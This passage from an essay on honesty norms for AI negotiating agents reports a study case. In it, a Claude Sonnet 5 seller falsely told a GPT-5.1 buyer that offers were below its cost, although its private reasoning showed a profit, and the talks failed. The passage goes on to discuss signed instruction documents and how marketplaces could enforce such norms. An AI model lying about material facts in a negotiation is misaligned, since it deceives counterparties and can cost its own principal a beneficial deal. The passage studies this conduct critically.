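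Honesty can help both sides. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, it noted that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. It later refused 26 with the same excuse, and the talks failed. A price of 26 would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so a duty not to lie about costs might have led to a deal. The seller's written reasoning would have made the lie easy to prove, which is rarely possible with a human negotiator. But auditors would need access to that record, and a principal could get around the rule by giving the agent a false cost.

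Anthropic is also reportedly considering a digitally signed document that confirms a user's instructions and aims and the rules the agent must follow. This would help a counterpart check that an agent has the authority to make a deal, and a stable signed identity would make it harder for an agent to escape its reputation. An agent could also use the document to commit to a demand. If it can prove that its instructions forbid it to accept less than 60, it is in the position of the player who commits first in the 60/40 game. If both sides bring such documents, they may get nothing. Leaving price limits out of the signed part would reduce this danger.

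Norms adopted by one company bind only its own agents. An honest agent that meets one without such norms may be at a disadvantage, as the unconditional cooperators were against greedy agents. Anyone can also run an open model with whatever instructions they like. A marketplace can enforce rules better because it can require signed identities, keep records of negotiations and exclude agents that cheat. But its rules don't cover private negotiations, including many over wages and rents, where the weaker party often has the fewest alternatives.
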